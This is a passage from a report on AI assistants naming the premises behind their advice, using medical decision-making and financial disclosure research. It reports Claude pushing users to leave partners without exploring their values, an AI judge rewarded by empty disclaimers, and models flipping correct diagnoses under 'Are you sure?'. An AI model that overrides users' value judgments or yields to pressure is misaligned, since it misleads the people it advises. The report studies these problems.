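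Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a correct answer alone, 71% of people had a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. The drop was about as large for wrong answers. This is a problem for the policy of naming premises only when users ask, because a fluent explanation makes them less likely to ask.

These results don't count directly against surfacing, because an explanation usually argues for an answer, whereas "This assumes your job is secure" shows the homeowner when to reject the advice. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Giving people a reason to doubt an answer can evidently help, if they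 notice it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of how explanations affect reliance conflict. It distinguishes explanations that support a model's verdict from those that explain its uncertainty, and suggests that the second kind may reduce over-reliance. Naming a disputed forecast is closer to explaining uncertainty. But experiments with factual questions can't show whether people make choices that suit their values.

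In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. They regard treating a doctor as an authority as common and appropriate, and consider deference harmful only if it has one of these effects.

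In the conversations that put users' value judgments at risk, users asked things like "am I wrong" and "what should I do". In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without helping users clarify what they valued in a relationship. Users rarely disagreed. The advice to leave relied on a value premise about what treatment is acceptable and an empirical premise that the user's account of their partner was fair.

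Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this kind. When the researchers included moderate cases and the other two kinds of risk, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for software development. Under the classification, assistants are safest when they offer several perspectives "without imposing judgment", so these rates may include some conversations in which a user knowingly asked for a verdict and got one.

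These figures measure the potential for harm. In that week's conversations, the researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't their own, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They did find users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Their complaint, that the words they sent were not really their own, is much the same as Zeiser's.

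Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. It could also be a short-term preference that people later regret, since ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. Either way, the result adds to the concern that training for high ratings could discourage assistants from naming their premises.

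A developer that trained against disempowering replies would have to avoid rewarding empty phrases. In a separate test with invented conversations, the researchers had Claude judge whether replies were disempowering. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently just because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Like a general disclaimer, that phrase doesn't identify a premise. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner would learn more from "I've only heard your side, and I'm assuming you couldn't forgive the lie."

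## Medicine: stating the values behind a recommendation

A man of 55 who is deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer faces a similar choice to the homeowner's. The answer depends partly on facts a doctor knows better than he does, and partly on how he would feel about outcomes that only he will live with. Doctors used to settle both parts for their patients. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have developed ways to separate them and have tested some in hundreds of trials.

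### Choices that depend on the patient

A *preference-sensitive decision* is a choice between reasonable options in which the best one depends on the person's values. Surgery for early breast cancer is often one. Many women have about the same chance of survival whether they have the whole breast removed or have only the lump removed and then get radiotherapy, so the choice depends on how much a woman minds losing the breast, having radiotherapy, or facing a higher chance that the cancer returns in that breast. Taking insulin for type 1 diabetes isn't a preference-sensitive decision, because people with the disease die without it.

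The usual method for such choices is *shared decision-making*, in which the clinician contributes the medical evidence and the patient contributes what matters to them. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, set out a three-step version that clinicians could learn quickly. After consulting other researchers and 316 doctors, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised the steps:

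1. In *team talk*, the clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support and asks about their goals.
2. In *option talk*, they compare the options, including the harms and benefits of each.
3. In *decision talk*, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient and helps them reach a decision that fits.

Option talk supplies the empirical premises, and decision talk supplies the value premises. But cancer doctors interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* said they didn't separate these two steps, because they discuss what patients want while going through the options.

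Team talk is easy to overlook, but people can't weigh options if they don't know they have any. *The Meaning of Screening* (Riches, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a pregnant woman who had thought genetic testing was simply part of pregnancy: "You do the tests that they ask you to do." She hadn't known that some women decline.

### A test for prostate cancer

The blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises in men with prostate cancer but can also rise for harmless reasons. Screening means offering the test to men without symptoms. It can catch a dangerous cancer early, but it also finds many slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

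The UK National Screening Committee advises the country's governments on which screening programmes to offer. Its *Modelling the outcomes of prostate cancer screening* (2025) estimates what would happen if 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 had a screening test. About 100 would test positive, and 34 would have a biopsy. Screening would save up to 2 lives. Up to 20 men would be overdiagnosed, and 12 of them would have unnecessary treatment.

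That is ten overdiagnoses for each death averted. Suppose a man thinks one overdiagnosis is *h* times as bad as a death from prostate cancer. Screening 1,000 men prevents 2 deaths and causes 20 overdiagnoses, which he considers as bad as 20*h* deaths, so screening does more good than harm only if *h* is less than one tenth. A man who would accept 15 overdiagnoses to avert one death should therefore have the test, but a man who would accept only 5 should not.

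The exchange rate sounds different depending on how someone describes the harm. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026), 36–50% of men have erectile problems six years after surgery or radiotherapy, and 5–13% have urinary incontinence. If all 12 overtreated men had one of these treatments, the same estimates would give the following figures:

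| Harm | Men affected per 1,000 screened | Men affected per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| A cancer diagnosis they didn't need | 20 | 10 |
| Treatment they didn't need | 12 | 6 |
| Erectile problems after that treatment | About 4 to 6 | About 2 to 3 |

The rows describe overlapping groups of men, so an adviser could make screening sound better or worse by choosing which row to quote. The calculation also leaves out some harms, such as painful biopsies and the side effects of necessary treatment.

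The recommendation depends on the forecast as well as the weighting. If screening 1,000 men saved one life instead of two and still caused 20 overdiagnoses, the test would make sense only for men who would accept more than 20 overdiagnoses to prevent one death, rather than more than 10. The man who would accept 15 should then decline the test, although his values haven't changed. He needs to know both the forecast and the weighting to see why the advice might be wrong for him.

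Studies of breast screening suggest that people vary widely in how many overdiagnoses they would accept to avoid one death. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian guideline panel, describes a survey of 803 people in the Netherlands and Australia. Between 50% and 57% said they would always attend, even with six overdiagnoses for each death avoided. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* cites an earlier study in which women accepted an average of 14.1. These findings may not apply to prostate cancer, whose treatment has different side effects. Some survey answers may also be poorly informed, since only 33% of respondents could pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

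In March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee decided against offering prostate cancer screening to all men because it concluded that screening would probably do more harm than good. *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026) lists incontinence and impotence among the main harms but doesn't say how many cases would outweigh a life saved. The conclusion combines a forecast of screening's effects with a judgment about how much each effect matters, though it reads like a purely factual finding.

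The weighting appears in the UK National Screening Committee's account of its economic model. The model measures health with EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The questionnaire doesn't ask about sex or continence, and the committee acknowledges that its connection to the harms of screening is "not always obvious". Researchers compared the average scores of men with prostate cancer and men of the same age without it, and used the difference to calculate *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. The model values each of these years at £20,000, a figure the committee says is open to debate.

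An individual can weigh the benefits and harms of screening differently from a national programme, which needs one set of weights for everyone. Men over 50 without symptoms can still ask their GP for a PSA test, and one who fears cancer far more than impotence could reasonably do so without thinking the committee was wrong. An assistant that told him only that "experts advise against screening" would be presenting a decision about a national programme as personal advice.

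The committee's decisions about other groups rested on different premises. It recommended testing men aged 45 to 61 every two years if they have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers, because they are more likely to develop aggressive cancers. The government accepted this for England, where testing is expected to begin in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026). The committee didn't recommend a programme for Black men, who have a higher risk of prostate cancer, because it was uncertain whether screening them would do more good than harm. In its *Screening Update* (2026), the charity Prostate Cancer Research "strongly" disagrees with the decision, arguing that it leaves out most men at higher risk and doesn't reflect current evidence. This dispute is mainly about empirical premises,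 so asking a Black man how he feels about side effects wouldn't resolve it.

### Value statements in guidelines

Most medical recommendations come from guideline panels, which write for doctors and never meet the patients. More than 100 organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to turn evidence into recommendations. Under GRADE, a panel makes a *strong* recommendation when it expects almost all informed patients to want the same option, and a *weak* or *conditional* one when it expects many to choose differently. Panels are also expected to state the values behind their recommendations, especially when the choice is close.

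The American College of Chest Physicians' 2004 guidelines on preventing blood clots show why stating values helps. Two panels had to choose between aspirin and clopidogrel, a newer drug that was then much more expensive. The main evidence was CAPRIE, a trial of about 19,000 people published in 1996. Each year, 5.8% of those taking aspirin and 5.3% of those taking clopidogrel had a stroke or heart attack or died of vascular disease.

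The panel on stroke suggested clopidogrel and said that this choice placed "a relatively high value on a small absolute risk reduction in stroke rates" and a relatively low value on saving money. The panel on blocked leg arteries suggested aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large expense for a small benefit.

Without these statements, a doctor might have concluded that clopidogrel worked better for stroke patients, but in the trial its advantage was larger among people with diseased leg arteries. The statements also made it easier to see when the advice needed revising. Once cheap generic versions of clopidogrel became available, the second panel's reason for preferring aspirin became much weaker.

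"Relatively high value" is still vague, since readers can't tell from it how much benefit would justify the expense. The college's 2012 guidelines were more precise. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the panel treated a stroke as about three times as bad as a major bleed outside the brain. A patient who would rather risk several bleeds than one stroke can compare that figure with their own view.

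The quality of a panel's value statements depends on how well the panel knows what patients want, and guidelines have often paid little attention to patients' preferences. *How Well Do Guidelines Incorporate Evidence on Patient Preferences?* (Chong et al., 2009) found that North American guidelines used less evidence about patients' preferences than about how well treatments work. The study compared the research that panels cited, so it doesn't show what share of panels stated their values as GRADE recommends.

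### What the law requires doctors to disclose

In the UK, doctors have a legal duty to tell patients about risks that matter to them. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and women with diabetes have a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because serious injury to the baby was rare. The obstetrician also believed that most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew, and that a caesarean wasn't in their interests. Montgomery's son was deprived of oxygen during the birth and has cerebral palsy.

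The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second part protects people with unusual concerns, such as a violinist who worries about a slight risk of numb fingers. A doctor can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and patients can choose not to hear about the risks.

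Lady Hale, one of the judges, said that the obstetrician's view of caesareans looked like a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable, and did "not look like a purely medical judgment". In this report's terms, the advice depended on a value premise that the patient might well have rejected, but she had no chance to do so because the obstetrician didn't state it.

*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited which alternatives a doctor has to mention. Neil McCulloch died after his heart stopped, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. The cardiologist hadn't considered them appropriate in his case. The Supreme Court ruled that doctors can use professional judgment to decide which treatments are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their decision. If ten treatments are possible and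 a doctor properly judges that only four are reasonable, the doctor has to discuss all four, not just the one they prefer.

This division makes sense when a treatment is unsuitable for medical reasons, since a patient gains little from a list of drugs that wouldn't help. But judging an option unreasonable can also involve values. A doctor might rule out an operation because the recovery is so hard, even though a patient who badly wants to walk again would willingly go through it. If the doctor never mentions the operation, the patient can't object to that decision.

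### Whether it helps patients

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain a choice, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters to them. The largest review of their effects is Stacey, Lewis and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The comparison groups received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

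| Outcome | Effect of decision aids |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Accurate understanding of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| An informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference |

Using an aid during an appointment made it only 1.5 minutes longer on average, which is encouraging if the worry is that stating premises takes too long. However, only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the result on whether people's choices matched their values, and Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in it. The evidence that decision aids inform people is much stronger than the evidence that they help people make choices that suit them better.

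Because a decision aid combines facts with questions about values, these trials can't show how much the questions contribute. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials that tested the questions separately. In these *values clarification* exercises, people might rank outcomes, list pros and cons, or say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a side effect. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6).

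If 100 people do an exercise like this, about four more will avoid a choice that goes against what they care about than would without it. This gain is modest but worth having when the choice is about major surgery. The most effective method was *multicriteria decision analysis*, in which people rate how much each outcome matters to them and a program calculates which option fits those ratings best. This shows people what their values imply for the choice, rather than only asking them to think about those values.

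*Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* (Wong, Asim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight trials, only one of which measured whether women's choices matched their values. The choices matched for 94.2% of women who used the aid and 92.7% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily have been chance. Because so many women already chose in line with their values, even a perfect aid could have added only about 7 points. The result is still a useful warning for AI assistants, because the women in this trial used a website on their own rather than in a clinic.

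Decision aids also seem to have little effect on what people choose overall. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* combined 19 trials and found no significant effect on whether men had the test, though the evidence was low quality. The aids may still have helped. If some men decided to have the test after using one and a similar number decided against it, the total would stay the same even though more men had made the right choice for them.

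The interviews by Riches and colleagues give some idea of how questions about values can help. The 17 participants had used an app about prenatal screening that began with such questions. None of them called the questions helpful until the interviewers asked, but they then said the questions had prepared them for a worrying result or changed how they read the information that followed. One woman realised that a result wouldn't change what she did, so she declined the test.

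### What patients want, and what doctors think they want

*Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson et al., 2005) reports a survey of 2,765 US adults. In it, 52% preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, but 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinion. Many people who would let the doctor decide therefore still want a say in what the decision takes into account.

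Elwyn and colleagues accept that people may want information without full responsibility for the decision, and consider this compatible with shared decision-making. They note in an earlier article that some patients feel unsettled when they learn there is more than one option, and may feel abandoned if the doctor leaves the whole choice to them. A doctor can avoid both problems by saying "I'd suggest the operation, because you've told me that walking matters most", which gives the patient a recommendation and lets them correct the reason for it.

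Doctors can't safely skip that reason by guessing what a patient would say. In 2001 Devereaux and colleagues compared 63 doctors' views with those of 61 people at high risk of atrial fibrillation. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents strokes in people with this condition but causes bleeding. The potential patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people over two years in return for its protection, while the doctors would accept only 10.3. A doctor who relied on their own weighting could withhold a drug the patient would have wanted.

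Errors about a patient's priorities can be much larger. In *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (2012), Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn report that doctors thought 71% of women with breast cancer would count keeping their breast among their top priorities, but only 7% of the women did. The article calls such errors "preference misdiagnosis" and argues that they can do as much harm as getting the disease wrong. An assistant usually has much less to go on than these doctors, who had trained for years and met their patients in person.

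### Values in medical AI

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised the problem of hidden values in medical AI in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019). Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. If such a program ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its ranking puts a longer life ahead of comfort or independence. Doctors had spent decades moving away from "doctor knows best", and McDougall feared that software would lead to "computer knows best" instead. She proposed *value-flexible* AI, which would rank treatments by what each patient says matters to them.

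Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that this isn't enough. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. A program designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, but her doctor can't tell her why. The program may have given no weight to the birth, or it may have predicted that she wouldn't live long enough even with chemotherapy, in which case she might choose palliative care herself.

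Knowing what the program was designed to maximise doesn't tell Alice which explanation is right. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that patients are owed a justification in terms of their own values, even when the recommendation is correct and they have good reason to trust it. A doctor who says "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years" may well choose the right treatment, but still treats the decision as the doctor's to make.

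One of their objections to value-flexible AI is less serious for today's assistants. They doubt that a program could have a setting for every event that might matter to a patient, such as a grandchild's birth, but Alice can tell a chatbot about the birth and it can take that into account. The harder problem is that the reasons it then gives her may not be the ones that produced its answer.

The values in a model's advice can also change with its instructions. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy who might benefit from growth hormone. It supported the treatment when told to act as the boy's doctor, but recommended refusing it when told to act for an insurance company. The medical facts were the same, so the difference came from whose interests the model was told to serve.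 A company that offers an assistant can give it such instructions without patients ever seeing them.

Some researchers hope AI could predict what patients want, which would be especially useful when someone is unconscious. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values. The technical results were promising, but few of the systems had been tested in real care, and few helped patients think through their own priorities. Di Palma and colleagues argue that a prediction should never replace the patient's own account when the patient can give one.

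They also propose that the amount of disclosure should depend on how much the AI affected the recommendation. Patients don't need to hear about a spelling checker, but they should know if a risk estimate led the doctor to suggest a different treatment, and they should be able to question the system's goal. The framework is untested, and a single author did the coding behind it. Its disclosure rule is still close to the test for a decisive premise.

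### Advice without a clinician

These methods are meant to be used with a clinician. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* says decision aids should supplement a consultation, not replace it. The trials therefore can't show what happens when someone reads about their options in a chatbot and acts without seeing a clinician. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) reports that patients want AI to support doctors, not replace them. But many people consult an assistant because they can't get an appointment.

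A chatbot has not examined the man who asks it about PSA screening, and he may not mention that he has trouble urinating. Screening figures apply to men without symptoms, so a man with symptoms needs a doctor to investigate them, however he feels about overdiagnosis. The assistant has to say it is assuming he has no symptoms, or ask whether he has any, before his values become relevant.

Clinicians also choose which options to present. Under *McCulloch*, a doctor can leave out treatments that responsible colleagues would agree are unreasonable, and a court can later examine that judgment. An assistant that lists three treatments has made a similar selection, but the user can't tell whether it left out a fourth because the evidence was poor, because it assumed the user wouldn't tolerate the side effects, or because it never considered that treatment. If it excluded a treatment because of the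 side effects, it should say so, since the user should decide whether they are tolerable.

Clinicians can also notice when someone has misunderstood. An assistant can check that the user has understood, but it can't see whether they look worried. Most people in the breast screening survey couldn't identify what overdiagnosis meant, so asking a user "How many overdiagnoses would you accept per life saved?" is unlikely to get a meaningful answer. A plain description works better, such as "Some men are left impotent by surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed them."

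Users need an outside source to check a medical fact, because asking the assistant to reconsider is a poor substitute for a second opinion. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" after a diagnosis, without giving them any new information. The models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

The value statements in guidelines are easier to carry over, because panels also write for people they have never met. An assistant that knows only that a man is 55 and has no symptoms could tell him:

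"The UK doesn't offer routine PSA screening to men at average risk. For every 1,000 men tested, screening may save up to two lives, but up to 20 men learn they have a cancer that would never have harmed them, and about 12 of those have treatment they didn't need. It's reasonable to ask your GP for the test if avoiding a death from prostate cancer matters more to you than the risk of impotence or incontinence from treatment, and reasonable to skip it if not. The trade-off is different if you are Black, have a close relative who had prostate cancer, or carry a BRCA2 variant."

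The answer takes less than a minute to read and includes both kinds of premise. It doesn't make a single recommendation because the assistant doesn't yet know which outcome the man fears more. If he replies that his father died of prostate cancer and he would accept almost any side effect to avoid the same death, the assistant learns about his risk as well as his values. It can then recommend that he talk to his GP about having the test, and restate his reasons so that he can correct them.

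## Financial advice: what disclosure rules achieve

US securities law has relied on disclosure since the Securities Act of 1933, under which investors later sued Omnicare. Regulators in many countries now make financial advisers tell clients about fees, risks and conflicts of interest. Researchers have tested whether this protects clients and have often found that it works poorly. But most of the experiments tested disclosure of the adviser's interests, such as a commission, rather than the assumptions behind the advice.

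### Three duties

Suppose the homeowner with £300 a month to spare asks a human adviser, who recommends a share fund. The adviser may have three separate duties:

- *Disclosing interests* means telling the homeowner about any commission on the fund.
- *Assumption disclosure* means telling them that the recommendation assumes, for example, that they won't need the money for ten years.
- *Suitability* means recommending only what fits the homeowner's finances and attitude to risk.

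Meeting one of these duties doesn't satisfy the others. An adviser can disclose a commission and still recommend shares to someone who is about to lose their job. Another might earn no commission and recommend a suitable fund without mentioning the forecast behind the recommendation.

Under Regulation Best Interest, US brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must disclose in writing all material facts about their conflicts of interest. The regulation counts any interest that might sway a broker "consciously or unconsciously" as a conflict. Brokers also give customers Form CRS, a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts.

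Brokerage firms can't comply with the SEC's Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a law firm's summary, explains that customers can't waive the rule's protections. Firms must also limit incentives that could lead their staff to put their own interests ahead of customers', and they can't run time-limited sales contests for particular investments.

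Under the same regulation's suitability duty, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a particular customer's best interest, given details such as their age, other investments, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. However, the regulation doesn't expressly require the broker to tell the customer which of those details the recommendation depends on.

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, comes closer to requiring this. A firm that advises an ordinary investor must provide a suitability report explaining how the advice fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including how long they want to invest and how much they can afford to lose. A client who reads "You told us you won't need this money for ten years" can object if they plan to buy a house in two. But the report doesn't have to include what the firm would have recommended to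 someone who needed the money sooner.

### Rules about assumptions

US rules on disclosing assumptions mostly cover projections and automated tools. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has a rule called *Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools*, which applies to interactive programs that simulate how likely different investment results are. A broker that offers such a tool must describe its "limitations and key assumptions" clearly and prominently, and say whether it favours certain investments.

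The broker must also display a fixed warning that the projections are hypothetical and don't guarantee future results, but the warning doesn't identify any assumption.

In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US investment regulator, published guidance on robo-advisers, which use algorithms to manage people's investments. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017) lists the suggested disclosures, including the algorithm's functions, assumptions, limitations and risks. SEC staff (2017) offered these as suggestions for meeting existing duties. Another law firm's commentary, Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers' Disclosure, Suitability and Compliance Obligations*, argued that robo-advisers should have to disclose only material assumptions. That would be close to naming only decisive premises,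 if "material" means material to the client's choice.

US brokers have faced tighter limits on publishing forecasts. Until recently, FINRA banned them from projecting an investment's performance in their communications, with three exceptions. One was for investment analysis tools. Another, according to a 2026 SEC notice, allowed calculators showing how much savings would grow at an assumed rate, as long as they didn't predict how likely that rate was.

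In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, which Almazora (2026) describes in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. Brokers will be able to publish projections if they give the intended audience enough information to understand the assumptions and the risks of relying on them. FINRA (2026) had proposed an explicit requirement that brokers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. After firms objected, FINRA dropped the requirement, saying that its general standards already rule out unreasonable projections.

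FINRA still expects brokers to show these projections only to investors with the money and expertise to evaluate them, which generally excludes the wider public. This suggests that FINRA doesn't think stating an assumption is enough to protect someone who can't judge it. By contrast, a general-purpose chatbot can tell any homeowner what shares are likely to return.

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms* (2024) reports that FINRA reminded brokers that its rules still apply when they use generative AI. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that went beyond disclosure and required firms to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The FCA's call for AI providers to explain the limits of chatbot guidance is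 more relevant to people who ask ChatGPT about their savings, because they are usually not dealing with a registered adviser.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

The best-known experiment on disclosing interests comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives a detailed account. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and clients, who worked through six jars of coins:

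1. An adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a client.
2. The client read the suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.
3. The client estimated the jar's value and earned more for being accurate.

The clients estimated how much money was in jars, which held an average of $18.16. Some advisers, like the clients, earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimate was too high. The researchers told some clients about this conflict in large, bold type directly below the advice.

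| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value suggested by advisers | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Gap between the suggestion and the adviser's own estimate | Less than $1 | $3.32 | More than $7 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the client knew about the conflict. Clients became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. Those who read the disclosure discounted the advice by about $4 more than clients whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher, so their estimates ended up about 28% higher. They also made significantly larger errors than clients who didn't know about their adviser's conflict.

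Clients' estimates were higher when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden, but this could have been chance. Advisers without a conflict tended to undervalue the jars, so their advice was, on average, only slightly closer to the truth than advice from those with a hidden conflict. Cain therefore also measured clients' errors against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict, and disclosure still made the errors larger. Telling clients the true values during the last three rounds didn't appear to help them.

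*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways disclosure could make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice ("strategic exaggeration"), and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned ("moral licensing"). In a follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict of interest. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was more mixed, because some advisers toned down their advice to keep it believable.

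Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two die rolls, each with its own list of prizes. In a pilot test for the first experiment, 98% preferred the better list. An adviser with a conflict of interest won a prize only if the chooser picked the worse list. The choosers could see all the prizes and made their choice in front of the adviser, who was a stranger.

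The table shows how many chose the worse list when their adviser had a conflict of interest. In the third experiment, some choosers learned about the conflict from a private note instead of from the adviser.

| Experiment | Conflict not disclosed | Adviser disclosed it | Private note disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | 76% | Not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | Not tested |
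| Private note | Not tested | 75% | 53% |

When advisers had no conflict of interest, only 7% of choosers picked the worse list. When advisers themselves disclosed a conflict, choosers trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Sah and colleagues suggest that "I get a prize if you choose B" sounds like a request for a favour. Choosers resisted bad advice better when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

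People also comply because refusing can seem like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which people worried about appearing to distrust an adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest. In one, a field experiment, both sides had money at stake.

### Replications and field evidence

The finding that disclosure can make advice worse has held up better than the finding that it harms clients. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), clients estimated the selling prices of houses with help from better-informed advisers. When Sah repeated the experiment in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but there was little or no sign that clients' estimates were higher or less accurate.

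Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce or increase advisers' bias, depending on whether they think the norm is to put clients first or themselves first. The same disclosure rule might therefore work better in a profession with a strong duty to clients than in one where everybody expects a sales pitch.

Cain and Banker (2020) are more pessimistic, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers often don't notice their own bias, so they can recommend a fund sincerely and give a client little reason to doubt them.

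Outside the laboratory, disclosure may change little. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) describes a medical field study by Rose and colleagues in which disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' conflicts of interest but didn't affect whether they attended appointments. Patients may have ignored the information, or they may have considered it and still wanted to see the doctor.

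Loewenstein and colleagues report that a second opinion can help. People who heard only from an adviser with a conflict of interest took the advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion helped only under nearly perfect conditions, which included both opinions arriving together and the biased advice being clearly biased. A homeowner could easily consult another chatbot, but it might share the first one's premises. For example, all six models in the battery task always paid extra for privacy.

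### Whether investors understand what they read

Before the SEC adopted Form CRS in 2019, it hired the research organisation RAND to test a draft. In a survey of 1,816 people, nearly 90% said the form would help them make informed decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. But interviews in the same study showed that people hadn't absorbed what they had read.

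The survey asked for people's opinions of Form CRS. It didn't test whether they understood it, as the Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* points out. More than half of respondents thought the form was too long, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Releases Investor Testing Report on Form CRS* (2018).

The Consumer Federation of America's *Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018) describes a second test, in which Kleimann Communications Group held 90-minute interviews in three cities. The draft was meant to explain how brokers differ from investment advisers, but it confused people and may even have misled them, according to the federation's *Independent Testing Shows SEC's Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Form* (2018). The federation helped commission the research and had campaigned for changes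 to the SEC's plans, but the result is consistent with RAND's interviews. The SEC revised the form after these tests, so they don't show how well people understand the current version.

The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, makes financial firms responsible for whether customers understand what they are told. Firms must communicate in a way that helps customers make informed decisions and, where appropriate, test their messages before using them. A firm can therefore breach the duty even if everything it tells customers is true.

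AI developers could easily make the same mistake as someone who read only RAND's survey. If they asked users whether seeing an assistant's assumptions was helpful, most would probably say yes. Developers would learn more by asking users what would make the advice wrong for them. A homeowner who understood "This assumes your job is secure" should be able to answer without looking back at the conversation.

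### Whether stated assumptions fail in the same way

The experiments on conflicts of interest didn't test disclosure of assumptions, so they can't show directly whether it works. But they identify several reasons disclosure fails, and some of these apply less to assumptions.

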